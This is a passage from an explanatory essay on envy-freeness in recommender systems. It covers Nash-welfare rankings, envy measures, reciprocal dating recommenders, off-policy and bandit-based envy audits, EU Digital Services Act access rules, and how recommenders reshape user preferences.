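| **Proportional to merit** | Rosa | Rosa 30%, Sam 70% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| **Random order** | Each half the time | Each half the time | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Highest product of impacts** | Rosa | Sam | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

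Rosa's merit is 1.3 and Sam's is 0.7, so the second policy divides the two first places in that ratio. Sam envies Rosa by 0.14, and he would do better if the site ranked the two of them by coin toss.

The problem can get worse as the market grows. Saito and Joachims construct a market with n users and n items in which the best item is n times as relevant as the worst. With 100 items, proportional exposure gives the worst item less than 4% of the impact it would have in a random order. If the worst item were given the best item's positions in the rankings, it would have at least 50 times as much impact as it has under proportional exposure.

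### Maximizing the product of impacts

Their alternative, in the last row of the table, is to maximize the product of all the items' impacts, which economists call *Nash welfare*. The product is zero if any item has no impact, so the best policy gives every item some impact. The scale of an item's relevance scores doesn't affect which policy is best. Doubling all of Sam's scores, for example, would double the product under every policy.

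When users look only at the first place, this policy is free of envy among items. The proof is short. Let X(m, i) be the share of user m's first places that goes to item i, and let Iᵢ be item i's impact. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing Σ log Iᵢ. Moving a little of user m's first place from item j to item i changes this sum in proportion to r(m, i)/Iᵢ − r(m, j)/Iⱼ. At the maximum no such move helps, so each user's first place goes only to items with the highest ratio r(m, i)/Iᵢ. Call that ratio p(m). Then, for every item i,

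Σ p(m) · X(m, i) = Σ r(m, i) · X(m, i) / Iᵢ = 1,

and with the places of any other item j, item i would have an impact of

Σ r(m, i) · X(m, j) ≤ Iᵢ · Σ p(m) · X(m, j) = Iᵢ,

with all sums over the users m. This is the economists' market with equal budgets again. The price of user m's first place is p(m), and every item spends a budget of 1.

Longer lists complicate this, because an item can't occupy two places in the same list. Saito and Joachims prove an approximate version for lists of K places. If every item has at least K + 1 similar items, whose relevance to any user differs from its own by at most ε, and there are not too many items per user, then envy is at most on the order of ε.

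The method can make rankings less relevant to users, most clearly in the market with 100 users and 100 items. All items there gain most from the same users, so envy-freeness requires every item to have equally valuable places. Maximizing the product therefore gives every item the impact it would have in a random order, even though the best item is 100 times as relevant as the worst. If users look only at the first place, they get about half of the maximum possible relevance, compared with about 80% under proportional exposure.

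Saito and Joachims object to proportional exposure partly because nobody can justify its particular link between merit and exposure. But in a market like this, envy-freeness also implies a particular link, under which items get no extra exposure for merit. They also offer an adjustable version, which raises each impact to the power Meritᵢ^α before multiplying. Setting α = 0 gives the plain product, and higher values favour more relevant items. This is useful, but choosing α means deciding how much merit should count, which is the decision they wanted to avoid.

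### How well it works

Saito and Joachims tested the method on simulated markets with 100 users, 50 items and lists of five. They varied how much users favored the same few items, and gave the method slightly inaccurate relevance scores. Maximizing the product left almost no envy at any level of popularity. When popularity was most concentrated, the policy that was best for users gave 80% of items at least 10% less impact than a random order would have. Proportional exposure did this to 40% of items, and the product method to none. The product method's rankings were less useful to users than those of the policy that was best for them, and the gap grew as popularity became more concentrated.

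With α = 1, envy was over 40% lower than with proportional exposure, and user utility was at most about 4% lower. On Delicious, a dataset of labelled web pages, α = 1 gave users slightly more utility than proportional exposure did but caused more envy. The plain product again left almost no envy. The two real datasets had no sellers, because each data point stood in for a user and each of its possible labels for an item.

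### Measuring envy among items

To summarize a policy in one number, Saito and Joachims use *Mean Max Envy*, which averages each item's envy towards the item it envies most:

(1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ [Impᵢ(Xⱼ) − Impᵢ(Xᵢ)],

where n is the number of items. In the example with Rosa and Sam, the score is 0.35 for the policy that is best for employers, 0.07 for proportional exposure and 0 for the other two.

*Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) tested Mean Max Envy and eight other measures on four recommenders, using data on music, beauty products, videos and films. Mean Max Envy never exceeded 0.004. It ranked the recommenders in much the same order as measures of how evenly exposure is spread, but its rankings tended to differ from those of relevance measures. It was also slow to compute, taking about half an hour on the larger datasets, because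 it compares every pair of items.

In another test, 1,000 simulated users were all initially recommended the same ten items, which were nearly always irrelevant to them. The researchers gradually replaced these until each of 10,000 items was recommended to the one user who wanted it. Mean Max Envy stayed below 0.0015 throughout. Rampisela, whose thesis includes this work and corrects a slip in the published formula, warns that such low scores give an illusion of fairness and advises measuring relevance and fairness separately.

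Much of the trouble seems to come from the scale, because Rampisela's version of the formula divides impact by the number of users, unlike Saito and Joachims's. At the start of the simulated test, almost every item could gain first place with its one interested user by taking over the best item's places. This is an envy of 1 on Saito and Joachims's scale, but only 0.001 after dividing by 1,000 users.

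The original score would still be about 0.7 at the end, because an item in tenth place envies the one at the top of the same list. The site could remove this envy by rotating the ten items. The measure is therefore more informative than its tiny values suggest, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much impact the items could have had.

### Do fair rankings make users envious?

Removing Sam's envy creates envy between the employers. The policy with the highest product shows Rosa to the first employer and Sam to the second. The second employer would rather see Rosa, whose relevance is 0.5, than Sam, whose relevance is 0.4. The site could show Rosa to both employers, but then neither would see Sam.

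Some rules that protect items don't have this side effect. Of the two kinds of quota that Do and colleagues compare, *equal exposure quotas* follow each category's share of the catalogue and leave users envy-free, while *taste-proportional quotas* follow each user's own tastes and may not. For a category S, the two quotas are

|S| / |A| and Σ ρₘ(a | c) over items a in S, divided by Σ ρₘ(a | c) over all items,

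where A is the whole catalogue and ρₘ(a | c) is user m's average reward from item a in context c.

Equal quotas are the same for every user, so any other user's policy πₙ also meets user m's quotas. Since πₘ is the best policy for m that meets those quotas, πₙ can't be better for m.

The proof fails for taste-proportional quotas, because πₙ may break user m's quotas and still be better for m. Do and colleagues give an example with four items in two categories, which are songs here:

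| | Jazz 1 | Jazz 2 | Folk 1 | Folk 2 | Jazz quota | Folk quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Omar** | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 40% | 60% |
| **Value to Petra** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 40% |

Omar's values add up to 2.5, of which folk accounts for 1.5, so folk gets 60% of his recommendations. The best policy fills each quota with his favourite song in that category, which gives him 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. With Petra's policy he would get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Petra's position mirrors his, so each envies the other by 0.04 and both would gain by swapping. Equal quotas would give each of them 0.9 and cause no envy.

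Omar loses out because he likes a second folk song, which raises the quota for folk even though the site never plays it to him. The problem disappears if each user likes only one category, or likes their favourite songs in several categories equally.

The result for equal quotas assumes that the site knows everyone's tastes and applies the quotas to each user separately. Even then, the quotas can make recommendations worse for some users, since someone who hates folk must still hear it half the time. A quota that covers all users together, like FairRec's guaranteed audience for each product, lets the site choose who sees the unpopular items, and those users may envy the rest.

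### When tastes differ

In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024), Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg studied how much users lose when a site protects items. In their model, each user sees one item, and the user and the item gain equally from the recommendation. The site first finds the highest utility it can guarantee to the worst-off item, as a share of what that item would get if everybody saw it. It then does the best it can for the worst-off user while keeping some or all of that guarantee.

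Suppose half of the users value song A at 0.9 and song B at 0.1, and the other half value them the other way round. If the site plays everyone their favourite, each song gets 90% of the most it could get, and the users lose nothing. But if all users value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, the strictest guarantee requires the site to play each song half the time, which lowers every user's utility from 0.9 to 0.5. No user then envies another, and neither song envies the other, so a test for envy on either side would not detect the loss.

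Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for two groups of users with opposite rankings of any number of items. The more one group outnumbers the other, the more the worst-off user loses. They conclude that a site should apply item guarantees to its whole population rather than to separate groups of similar users.

New users are at particular risk. A site with no data on them may assume that their tastes are the average of everybody else's. If the known users have opposite tastes, this average shows no strong preference for any item. Showing new users the items that nobody else wants then seems to do the least harm, although each new user has strong tastes. Without a guarantee for items, the worst-off user need not lose more than half of their utility because of the site's ignorance, but with the strictest guarantee the loss can come arbitrarily close to all of it.

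This worst case didn't appear in their experiment with a recommender for computer-science preprints, which measured utility by how similar a new paper's text was to an author's earlier papers. In samples of 200 papers and 500 authors, the worst-off author lost little until the guarantee reached about 90% of its maximum. The loss was larger among authors with similar interests, as the theory predicts. When the researchers hid the data on 10% of authors, the worst-off of these did badly. On average, though, the guarantee for papers didn't add to the harm from missing data, because these authors' recommendations were already very poor.

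### When people are on both sides

On a dating site, each person receives recommendations and is also recommended to others. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2025) extends Saito and Joachims's test to this case. The probability that person i sends person j a "like" is i's interest in j times the chance that i looks at j's place in the list. The two match if both send likes, and a person's utility is their expected number of matches.

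A person's *opportunity* consists of their positions in the lists shown to everyone on the other side. A man envies another man if he would expect more matches with the other man's opportunity while still seeing his own list. The policy is *doubly envy-free* if no one envies another person of the same sex in this way.

A doubly envy-free policy always exists, because the site can put every list in random order. Everybody on the same side then has the same opportunity. The loss in matches can be small. Suppose two men are certain to like the same woman. She would like the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.8, and she looks at second place half as often as first. Always putting the first man on top produces 1.4 matches on average, but the second man gets 0.4 and would get 0.8 in the first man's place. A random order removes his envy and produces 1.35 matches.

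Random order can also lose matches without reducing envy. If the woman looks only at first place and the second man has no interest in her, randomizing the order lowers the expected number of matches from 1 to 0.5. The second man gains nothing, and he wouldn't have envied the first man under the fixed order.

Tomita and Yokoyama therefore alternate between two steps. They adjust the lists that women see to maximize the product of the men's expected matches, then adjust the lists that men see to maximize the product of the women's. Each step is a convex problem but the joint problem isn't, so the method may not find the best overall policy. If it reaches a point where neither step can increase its product, the guarantees are like those of Saito and Joachims. There is no envy when people look only at first place, and little envy on longer lists if everyone has enough others who are nearly identical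 to them.

The table compares this method with one that tries to maximize matches. The simulations had 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, and the real data came from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating site. A pair counts as envious if the first person envies the second.

| | Matches, maximizing matches | Matches, Nash welfare | Envious pairs, maximizing matches | Envious pairs, Nash welfare |
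|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation, purely individual tastes** | 136.4 | 136.0 | 21 | 0.1 |
| **Simulation, strongly shared tastes** | 90.5 | 79.6 | 2,465 | 2 |
| **Japanese dating site** | 111.4 | 90.4 | 765 | 45 |

As in Greenwood and colleagues' model, fairness sacrifices almost nothing when tastes differ and much more when everybody likes the same people. On the dating site, the number of matches fell by 19%, though Tomita and Yokoyama call it competitive. That is a large loss for removing envy, since only about 1% of the 79,600 possible pairs were envious to begin with. The method also spread matches more evenly among both men and women.

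A site can choose a compromise between more matches and less envy by maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities raised to a power α between 0 and 1. On data from a speed-dating experiment with about 550 people, a fast approximation of the Nash method produced 132 matches and 35 envious pairs. With α = 0.2, there were 149 matches and 376 envious pairs. A simpler method, which repeatedly pairs people off, produced 180 matches and 1,754 envious pairs. These figures are simulated from estimated preferences, and nobody has yet tested the method on a live site.

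The word "doubly" refers to the two sides of the market, not to each person's two roles. The definition compares how prominently the site shows people to others, but not the lists they see themselves. A man on a doubly envy-free site could still prefer the women it recommends to someone else.

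## How can envy be audited when preferences are unknown?

The job site's logs record how Cleo reacted to her own ads, but not how she would have reacted to Ana's. More data of the same kind doesn't reveal these *counterfactual* reactions. An auditor can predict them, estimate them from variation in the logs, or run an experiment. Only the experiment measures them directly, but it can require a very large number of recommendations per user.

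### Scoring envy with predictions

Calculating envy from the site's own predictions is the easiest method, but it works badly because the site used the same predictions to choose the ads. When wrong predictions lead it to show Cleo the teaching ad, as in the earlier example, her predicted envy of Ana is zero, although her true envy is 0.1. If a site gives every user the policy with the highest predicted utility, predicted envy is always zero, however wrong the predictions are.

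The auditor could train a separate model, whose predictions might differ from those of the site's model. But if it is trained on the same logs, it also has no data on how Cleo reacts to engineering ads.

Researchers often hide some of each user's past interactions and count a recommended item as a success if it is among the hidden ones. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, scored seven recommenders this way on four datasets. Users' envy toward the person they envied most never averaged more than 0.0052, because swapping lists rarely gave anyone many more successes.

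I wouldn't take this as evidence that real envy is low. On one of the datasets, of short videos, each tested user had only about three hidden interactions among 6,423 videos. Another user's ten recommendations would probably miss all three, even if the first user would have enjoyed every one of the ten. The method treats a video the user never came across as one they didn't want. (The published scores also can't all be on one scale. The same table has between 39% and 91% of users with envy above 0.05, which would put the average at 0.019 or more.)

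### What logs can recover

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that a different policy, the *logging policy*, collected. To estimate what user n's policy is worth to user m, the auditor takes m's log of T recommendations and calculates

(1/T) · Σ rₜ · πₙ(aₜ | cₜ) / πₘ(aₜ | cₜ), summed over the log,

where rₜ is m's reaction to item aₜ in context cₜ. The ratio gives more weight to items that n's policy would have shown more often.

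Suppose Cleo sees the teaching ad nine times in ten and the engineering ad once in ten, and Ana always sees the engineering ad. In 1,000 showings, Cleo sees the engineering ad about 100 times and clicks on it about 70 times. Each click counts ten times, so the estimate is 700/1,000 = 0.7. This is correct, but its standard error is about 0.08, almost as large as Cleo's envy of 0.09. If she had seen the engineering ad all 1,000 times, the standard error would have been about 0.014.

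The method fails if Cleo only ever sees the teaching ad, because every item in her log then has a weight of zero, and so does the estimated value of Ana's policy. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove that the estimate falls short by exactly the value of whatever the logging policy never shows. This error always makes other people's recommendations look worse than they are, so the audit underestimates envy.

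Such gaps are normal. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) points out that in a large catalogue of films or music, only a small percentage of items may have any chance of appearing. Tanaka and colleagues add that large commercial systems often don't randomize at all. An auditor can fill the gaps with a model, but the result then depends on how accurate the model is.

Tanaka and colleagues offer a partial remedy for ranked lists. Even if a site always shows a user the same list, the user sometimes clicks the third item and sometimes the first. Their estimator therefore weights what happens after a click, such as a purchase, by the probability of that click under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In their example, a user clicks an item with probability 0.2 under the old policy and 0.48 under the new one, so each purchase of it counts 2.4 times.

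The estimate is unbiased if the auditor knows the click probabilities, the value of an item after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list, and the user had some chance of clicking on every item they might click on under the new policy. An auditor could use the estimate to check whether Cleo would prefer her own ten jobs in a different order, but not to evaluate a job that was never on her list.

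Another approach uses other people's reactions. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) covers logging policies that randomize for some people and not for others. Its method can compare two actions if the policy chose both of them among people with nearly the same features. A site could use it to estimate how people like Cleo react to engineering ads on average, but the estimate would miss any unusual tastes of her own, which may be why the site serves her badly.

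Display position causes a further error. If Cleo doesn't click on the tenth ad, she may have disliked it or never scrolled down to it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) shows that this ambiguity biases the usual estimates even when they correct for the logging policy's choices.

### Borrowing another user's recommendations

In a 2022 AAAI paper, Do and colleagues proposed running an experiment instead. Each time the audited user visits, the auditor shows them either their normal recommendation or what another user's policy would recommend in the same context. If Cleo searches for jobs in Leeds, the auditor can show her what the site would have shown Ana for that search, and her reaction provides the missing data about her preferences.

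They treat this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which involves learning about options with unknown average rewards by trying them. Each option, or *arm*, is a policy, each try, or *pull*, is one recommendation from it, and the reward is the user's reaction on a scale from 0 to 1. Arm 0, the *baseline*, is the user's own policy, and arms 1 to K are other users' policies. The user would get an average reward of μₖ from arm k, and envies someone if any of μ₁ to μ_K is higher than μ₀.

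An envy audit only has to establish whether any arm beats the baseline, whereas most bandit algorithms are designed to maximize reward or find the best arm.

### The algorithm

Their algorithm for a single user is called OCEF, for Online Certification of Envy-Freeness. The auditor chooses a tolerance for envy ε, a probability of error δ, and a number α that limits how much reward the user may lose. The algorithm then works as follows:

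1. Put all K borrowed policies on the active list.
2. Pick a policy from the list, for instance at random.
3. Show the user a recommendation from that policy, with two exceptions. Use the user's own policy if its confidence interval is wider than that of some active policy, or if borrowing now might take the user's average reward below the permitted minimum.
4. Observe the reaction and update the confidence intervals.
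5. Drop any policy whose upper bound is no higher than the lower bound for the user's own policy plus ε.
6. If some policy's lower bound is above the upper bound for the user's own policy, stop and report envy. If the list is empty, stop and report no envy above ε. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

A policy's confidence interval is its average reward so far, plus or minus a margin. With one convenient choice of a free parameter, the margin after N showings is

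2 · √( ln( (2(K + 1)/θ) · ln(2N) ) / N ), where θ = ln 2 · √(δ/6).

The margin has to be wide because the auditor checks the results after every showing. An ordinary 95% interval is right 95% of the time for a single check, but an auditor who keeps checking will eventually see a false alarm. With high probability, OCEF's intervals hold for all policies at all times simultaneously. With two borrowed policies and δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 showings is 0.16, compared with about 0.03 for an ordinary interval.

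The following table shows how long a comparison would take by this formula with ε = 0.05, assuming that the auditor uses both policies equally often and that the estimates match the true values.

| Borrowed policy's value minus the user's own | Showings of each policy | Result | Effect on the user's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | 340 | Dropped | −170 |
| **−0.05** | 11,000 | Dropped | −550 |
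| **0** | 45,000 | Dropped | 0 |
| **+0.025** | 180,000 | Dropped or envy | +4,500 |
| **+0.1** | 11,000 | Envy | +1,100 |

For Cleo, the nursing ad is worth 0.5 less than her own ad, and the engineering ad is worth 0.1 more. The auditor would drop Ben's policy after showing her the nursing ad about 340 times. After showing her the engineering ad about 11,000 times, it would find that she envies Ana. Cleo would lose 170 from the nursing ads and gain 1,100 from the engineering ads, a net gain of about 930.

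The audit would also take more than 22,000 showings, which is over a year at 50 ads a day. Do and colleagues assume that tastes and policies stay fixed during that time. An app that shows someone 500 short videos a day could finish the audit in about six weeks.

### Why the two verdicts differ

The verdicts "envy" and "no envy" can both be correct, because "envy" means that some policy is better than the user's own, by however little, while "no envy" means that none is better by more than ε. This happens, for example, if the best borrowed policy is better by 0.025.

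This overlap ensures that the audit ends. Suppose instead that the auditor could report envy only if it exceeded ε. If a policy was better by exactly ε, no finite amount of data would reliably show which side of the line it was on, and the audit could go on forever. With the overlap, the difference that the auditor has to detect for policy k is

ηₖ = max(μₖ − μ₀, μ₀ + ε − μₖ),

which is never less than ε/2. Ignoring logarithms, the number of showings grows with the sum of 1/ηₖ² over the borrowed policies, so doubling ε makes the worst case about four times shorter.

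Do and colleagues define the cost of an audit as the total reward that the user loses compared with seeing only their own recommendations. This cost grows more slowly than the duration, roughly with the sum of 1/ηₖ over the policies worse than the user's own. The user loses a lot of reward each time the auditor uses a much worse policy, but the auditor soon drops it. In the table, the user loses 170 in total to a policy worse by 0.5, and 550 to one worse by only 0.05.

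### Protecting the user's average reward

The minimum reward in step 3 requires that, at every time t,

(1/t) · Σ μ_{kₛ} ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀, summed over times s = 1 to t,

where kₛ is the policy that the auditor used at time s. With α = 0.1, the user must always have received at least 90% of their normal average. The auditor doesn't know the true values, so it makes a cautious calculation that assumes the borrowed recommendations were somewhat worse than they seemed.

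Since rewards can't be negative, the auditor can always show the user borrowed recommendations a share α of the time, and more often if they turn out well. A strict minimum can make the audit much longer, because the user then has to see many of their own recommendations between borrowed ones. When αμ₀ is small compared with ηₖ, the audit's duration grows with 1/(αμ₀ηₖ) instead of 1/ηₖ².

The rule protects only an average measured by the user's reactions, so it would allow the auditor to show a recovering gambler a few casino ads.

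### Auditing a whole system

Checking every user with OCEF means comparing each of the M users' policies with those of all the others, which takes about a trillion comparisons for a million users. Do and colleagues therefore relax the criterion in two ways. A user counts as envious only if more than a share γ of all policies are better for them than their own by more than ε. The system passes if at most a share λ of users are envious.

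Their second algorithm, AUDIT, draws a random sample of users, draws random policies for each of them to try, and runs OCEF for all the sampled users at the same time. The numbers it needs are

users: ln(3/δ) / λ, and policies for each user: ln(3 · users/δ) / ln(1/(1 − γ)),

both rounded up. With λ = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first is ln(60)/0.1 = 40.9, so the auditor samples 41 users. The second is ln(2,460)/ln(1/0.9) = 74.1, so each of them tries 75 policies.

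If more than 10% of users were envious, the chance that a random sample of 41 users included none of them would be below 0.9⁴¹ ≈ 0.013. If more than 10% of policies were better for a particular user, the chance that 75 random policies included none of them would be below 0.9⁷⁵ ≈ 0.0004. Neither calculation depends on the total number of users, so the same sample sizes are enough for a site with 2,000 users or two billion.

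The sample is small, but each user in it must see many recommendations. By the formula for OCEF's intervals, a user would have to see about 30,000 borrowed recommendations if all 75 policies were worse than the user's own by 0.3, and about 370,000 if they were all worse by 0.05. Both figures assume that the auditor already knows the value of the user's own policy precisely. A real audit would need a larger tolerance, tighter intervals or some way of sharing the work.

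An auditor can spread the recommendations borrowed from other users' policies across a group of similar users by treating the group as one user. Do and colleagues show that if members of each group have nearly the same tastes and policies, low envy between groups implies low envy between individuals. A thousand similar users could then see 30 borrowed recommendations each, instead of one user seeing all 30,000. But it is hard to know which users have similar tastes, because their tastes are what the auditor is trying to find out.

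AUDIT can also fail a system that satisfies the relaxed criterion. A pass certifies that criterion, but AUDIT reports that a system is not envy-free as soon as it finds one sampled user who envies one policy by any amount. Suppose 5% of users envy almost everybody else and the rest envy nobody. The system satisfies the relaxed criterion, but there is an 88% chance that the 41 sampled users include at least one of the 5%, and the system would then almost certainly fail.

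The audit can also miss a small group of favored users. If one user in 10,000 got much better recommendations that everyone else wanted, the 3,075 comparisons would include such a user's policy only about a quarter of the time. An auditor who suspects that a particular group does better or worse should sample from that group directly.

### The experiments

Do and colleagues first tested OCEF on four artificial problems, each with the user's own policy and nine others. They set ε = δ = 0.05 and averaged the results over 100 runs.

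| Problem | Value of own policy | Value of best other policy | Value of the rest | Effect of the audit on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All others equally bad** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Loss |
| **One better, rest equal to own** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Gain |
| **Own policy best, others vary** | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.04 | Loss |
| **Own policy second best, others vary** | 0.52 | 0.7 | 0.43 to 0.04 | Loss |

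Envious users don't always gain. In the last row, the user envies someone but has to try eight worse policies while the auditor looks for the better one. The loss was close to zero when α was very small, but the audit took much longer.

In every problem except the first, the audit was shortest at an intermediate value of α, which the theory doesn't predict. A fairly strict minimum makes the auditor use the user's own policy more often, which measures its value more precisely. Every comparison involves that value, so all of them get faster. If the minimum is too strict, the auditor learns too little about the borrowed policies, and the audit gets longer again.

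They then ran the full audit, with 41 users and 75 policies, on the simulated MovieLens and Last.fm recommenders described earlier. The more random recommenders were envy-free, and the less random ones were not. Users of the envy-free recommenders lost some reward, and lost more as α increased. Envious users of the less random recommenders gained reward, and gained more when the minimum was looser.

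The second result is encouraging because the people the system serves worst may benefit from the audit. But the average covers only the sampled users who were envious. A contented user of the same system would presumably lose a little, as users of the envy-free system did. The users were also simulated. Their reactions were random draws from fixed preferences, and they never got bored or left. In AIhub's *Interview with Virginie Do* (2022), Do describes the modelling assumptions as simple.

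### Access, consent and privacy

An auditor must be able to find out what a given user's policy would recommend in a given context, show that recommendation to someone else and record the reaction, but it doesn't have to build a recommender. Outsiders can't do this on their own, so Do and colleagues class it as an internal audit. They say that the auditor must follow the ethical standards for randomized experiments and check for privacy problems, but they assume that both issues have been resolved.

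The audit would give Cleo worse recommendations for a while, possibly about something as important as jobs, and mostly for other people's benefit, so it seems reasonable to ask for her consent. But people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, in which case the guarantee would cover only people like those who agreed. People might also click differently if they knew that some recommendations were meant for someone else.

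The audit also puts Ana's privacy at risk, although she sees nothing unusual. Her recommendations reflect her history, and may reveal that she is pregnant, ill or looking for a new job. One borrowed ad reveals very little, but thousands from the same unnamed person could amount to a detailed profile, particularly if Cleo knows some of the other users. The auditor could reduce this risk by borrowing only from people who agree, or by leaving out sensitive topics, but either choice would change what the audit measures.

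There seems to be no public report of a platform running such an audit. Three of the four researchers were at Meta AI when they published the method, but they report only simulations.

### What European rules allow

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more access to recommenders than before. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these include TikTok, LinkedIn and Temu, and since August 2026 also Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT.

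These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditors choose their own methods, and the platform must give them access to its algorithms, test environments and any personal data they need. With that access, the auditors could probably find out what Ana's policy would show Cleo. It is less clear that they could show it to Cleo herself, since she isn't in the test environment.

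The auditors also have no obvious reason to test for envy. They check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as explaining how its recommender works and offering a version without profiling, and none of these duties mentions envy. An auditor could argue that envy between, say, women and men is evidence of discrimination, which platforms must assess as a risk to fundamental rights.

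Auditors have so far struggled with much easier questions. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes KPMG, TikTok's auditor, as saying it could not determine whether users' settings had altered their recommendations appropriately throughout the audited period.

Researchers have a separate right to data, and the detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists what they can request, including what each user saw and did, the data behind personalized recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of its service to randomly chosen users. National regulators decide whether a request is necessary and proportionate, and can require researchers to work inside a secure system. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that the rules still don't settle which categories of data platforms must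 provide.

This right covers existing data, not new experiments. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request on the grounds that the data don't exist, and there are usually no data on how Cleo reacts to Ana's ads. The most useful data to request would be logs from periods when the platform randomized its recommendations, because off-policy estimates work best on those. Ordinary A/B tests are less useful, since they usually compare two versions of the whole system rather than two users' policies.

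Published code doesn't solve the problem either. X has released its recommender's code, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) identifies 13 places where the live system depends on models, settings or other parts missing from the release. Even the complete code would show only what X recommends, not how people would react to someone else's feed.

*Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) argues that platform data in general show what a system did but not how it affected people. It also reports that the platforms' research interfaces leave out about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Earlier projects avoided such gaps by collecting recommendations directly from volunteers.

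Researchers could adapt that approach to test for envy without the platform's help. They could collect the feeds of a few hundred volunteers, show each volunteer a mixture of their own and other people's recommendations without saying which is which, and ask for ratings. This would measure only what volunteers say they like, but it would let researchers ask people about recommendations that others received, such as the engineering ad in Cleo's case.

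## What can an audit show if the recommender shapes preferences?

An auditor who shows one user another user's recommendations needs time to compare the two sets, and tastes may change in the meantime. Do and colleagues assume that tastes and policies stay fixed until their 2022 audit ends. They think this is reasonable when significant changes take weeks, but the audit itself can take from several weeks to more than a year. They leave changing preferences to future work.

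The recommender may have changed what people want before the audit began, so making the audit longer or shorter wouldn't solve the whole problem. This *preference shaping* can remove envy without improving anybody's recommendations.

### Envy that fades by itself

Suppose a music service plays only pop to Tess and only jazz to Hugo. When Tess joins, she would much rather have jazz, but a year of pop changes her mind.

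| | Jazz (Hugo's music) | Pop (Tess's music) | Tess's envy of Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Tess when she joins** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Value to Tess a year later** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

The service never changed what it played her, but an auditor would have found strong envy on the first day and none a year later.

An audit that ran while her tastes were changing could give a third answer. If both values moved steadily and the auditor pooled all her reactions, jazz would average 0.65 and pop 0.55. The estimated envy would be 0.1, which matches her envy neither when she joined nor after her tastes changed. The audit's statistical guarantee would also fail, because its confidence intervals rely on each policy having one fixed average value for her.

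### Three tests

An auditor could ask whether Tess prefers the music recommended to Hugo over her own, judged by her present tastes, by her tastes before the service influenced them, or over her whole history with the service. The last comparison requires Tess to consider whether she would rather have received Hugo's recommendations from the start and become the listener they would have made her.

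To write these down, let u(π, θ) be the value of policy π to Tess when her tastes are θ. The first test compares her policy with Hugo's using her tastes now, and the second uses her tastes when she joined. For the third, let θₜ(π) be the tastes she would have at time t if she had received policy π from the start. One way to value a history of T periods is

V(π) = (1/T) · Σ u(π, θₜ(π)), summed over all times t.

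Tess envies Hugo's history if V is higher for his policy than for hers. Suppose a year of jazz would have raised her liking for it steadily from 0.8 to 0.9. Hugo's policy would then have given her 0.85 on average, compared with 0.55 from her own.

| Test | Tess's envy | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present preferences** | 0 | Her reactions today to both kinds of music | Misses envy that exposure has removed |
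| **Preferences before exposure** | 0.4 | Her reactions to both from before she joined | Gives no weight to what she has learned since |
| **Whole histories** | 0.3 | How she would have developed with Hugo's music | Favours systems that make people easy to please |

An ordinary experiment provides only the first kind of data. A service could collect the second by asking newcomers to rate a broad sample of music before it starts recommending any, although radio, friends and other services will already have influenced their tastes. Nobody can observe the third for an individual, because Tess can't live through the same year with two different sets of recommendations. An auditor would have to estimate it from similar people who received different recommendations.

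### Learning to like something

A good recommender would often fail the test based on earlier preferences. If Tess had disliked jazz at first and come to love it after months of listening, the test would still count her as envying people who got pop.

The PsyPost article *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* quotes the researcher Samsun Knight, who thinks a dominant streaming service in the 1980s might have buried hip-hop because the genre at first sounded abrasive to many people used to rock and roll. In his mathematical model of changing tastes, which involved no real listeners, a less precise recommender can make listeners better off in the long run because its mistakes introduce them to things they will learn to like.

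Some apparent changes of taste are changes of belief. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separates the two more carefully than most studies, using an experiment on the film site MovieLens. The researchers followed more than 1,000 users for six months. For each user, they divided the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers asked users about films from the second group without recommending them, and did neither with the third.

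Users watched about 1.2% of the films in the last group, 1.4% of those they had only answered questions about, and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. Drawing attention to a film therefore explains little of the effect. When users had been very unsure about a film they hadn't seen, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. A later version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), reports that recommendations influence what users watch by changing their beliefs, particularly among less experienced users.

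Suppose Tess valued pop at 0.4 only because she was wrong about what it sounded like. Her later value of 0.7 would then be the better guide, and the test that uses earlier preferences would treat her mistake as what she really wanted. But a recommender can also create false beliefs, so a change of belief isn't always an improvement.

### Sour grapes

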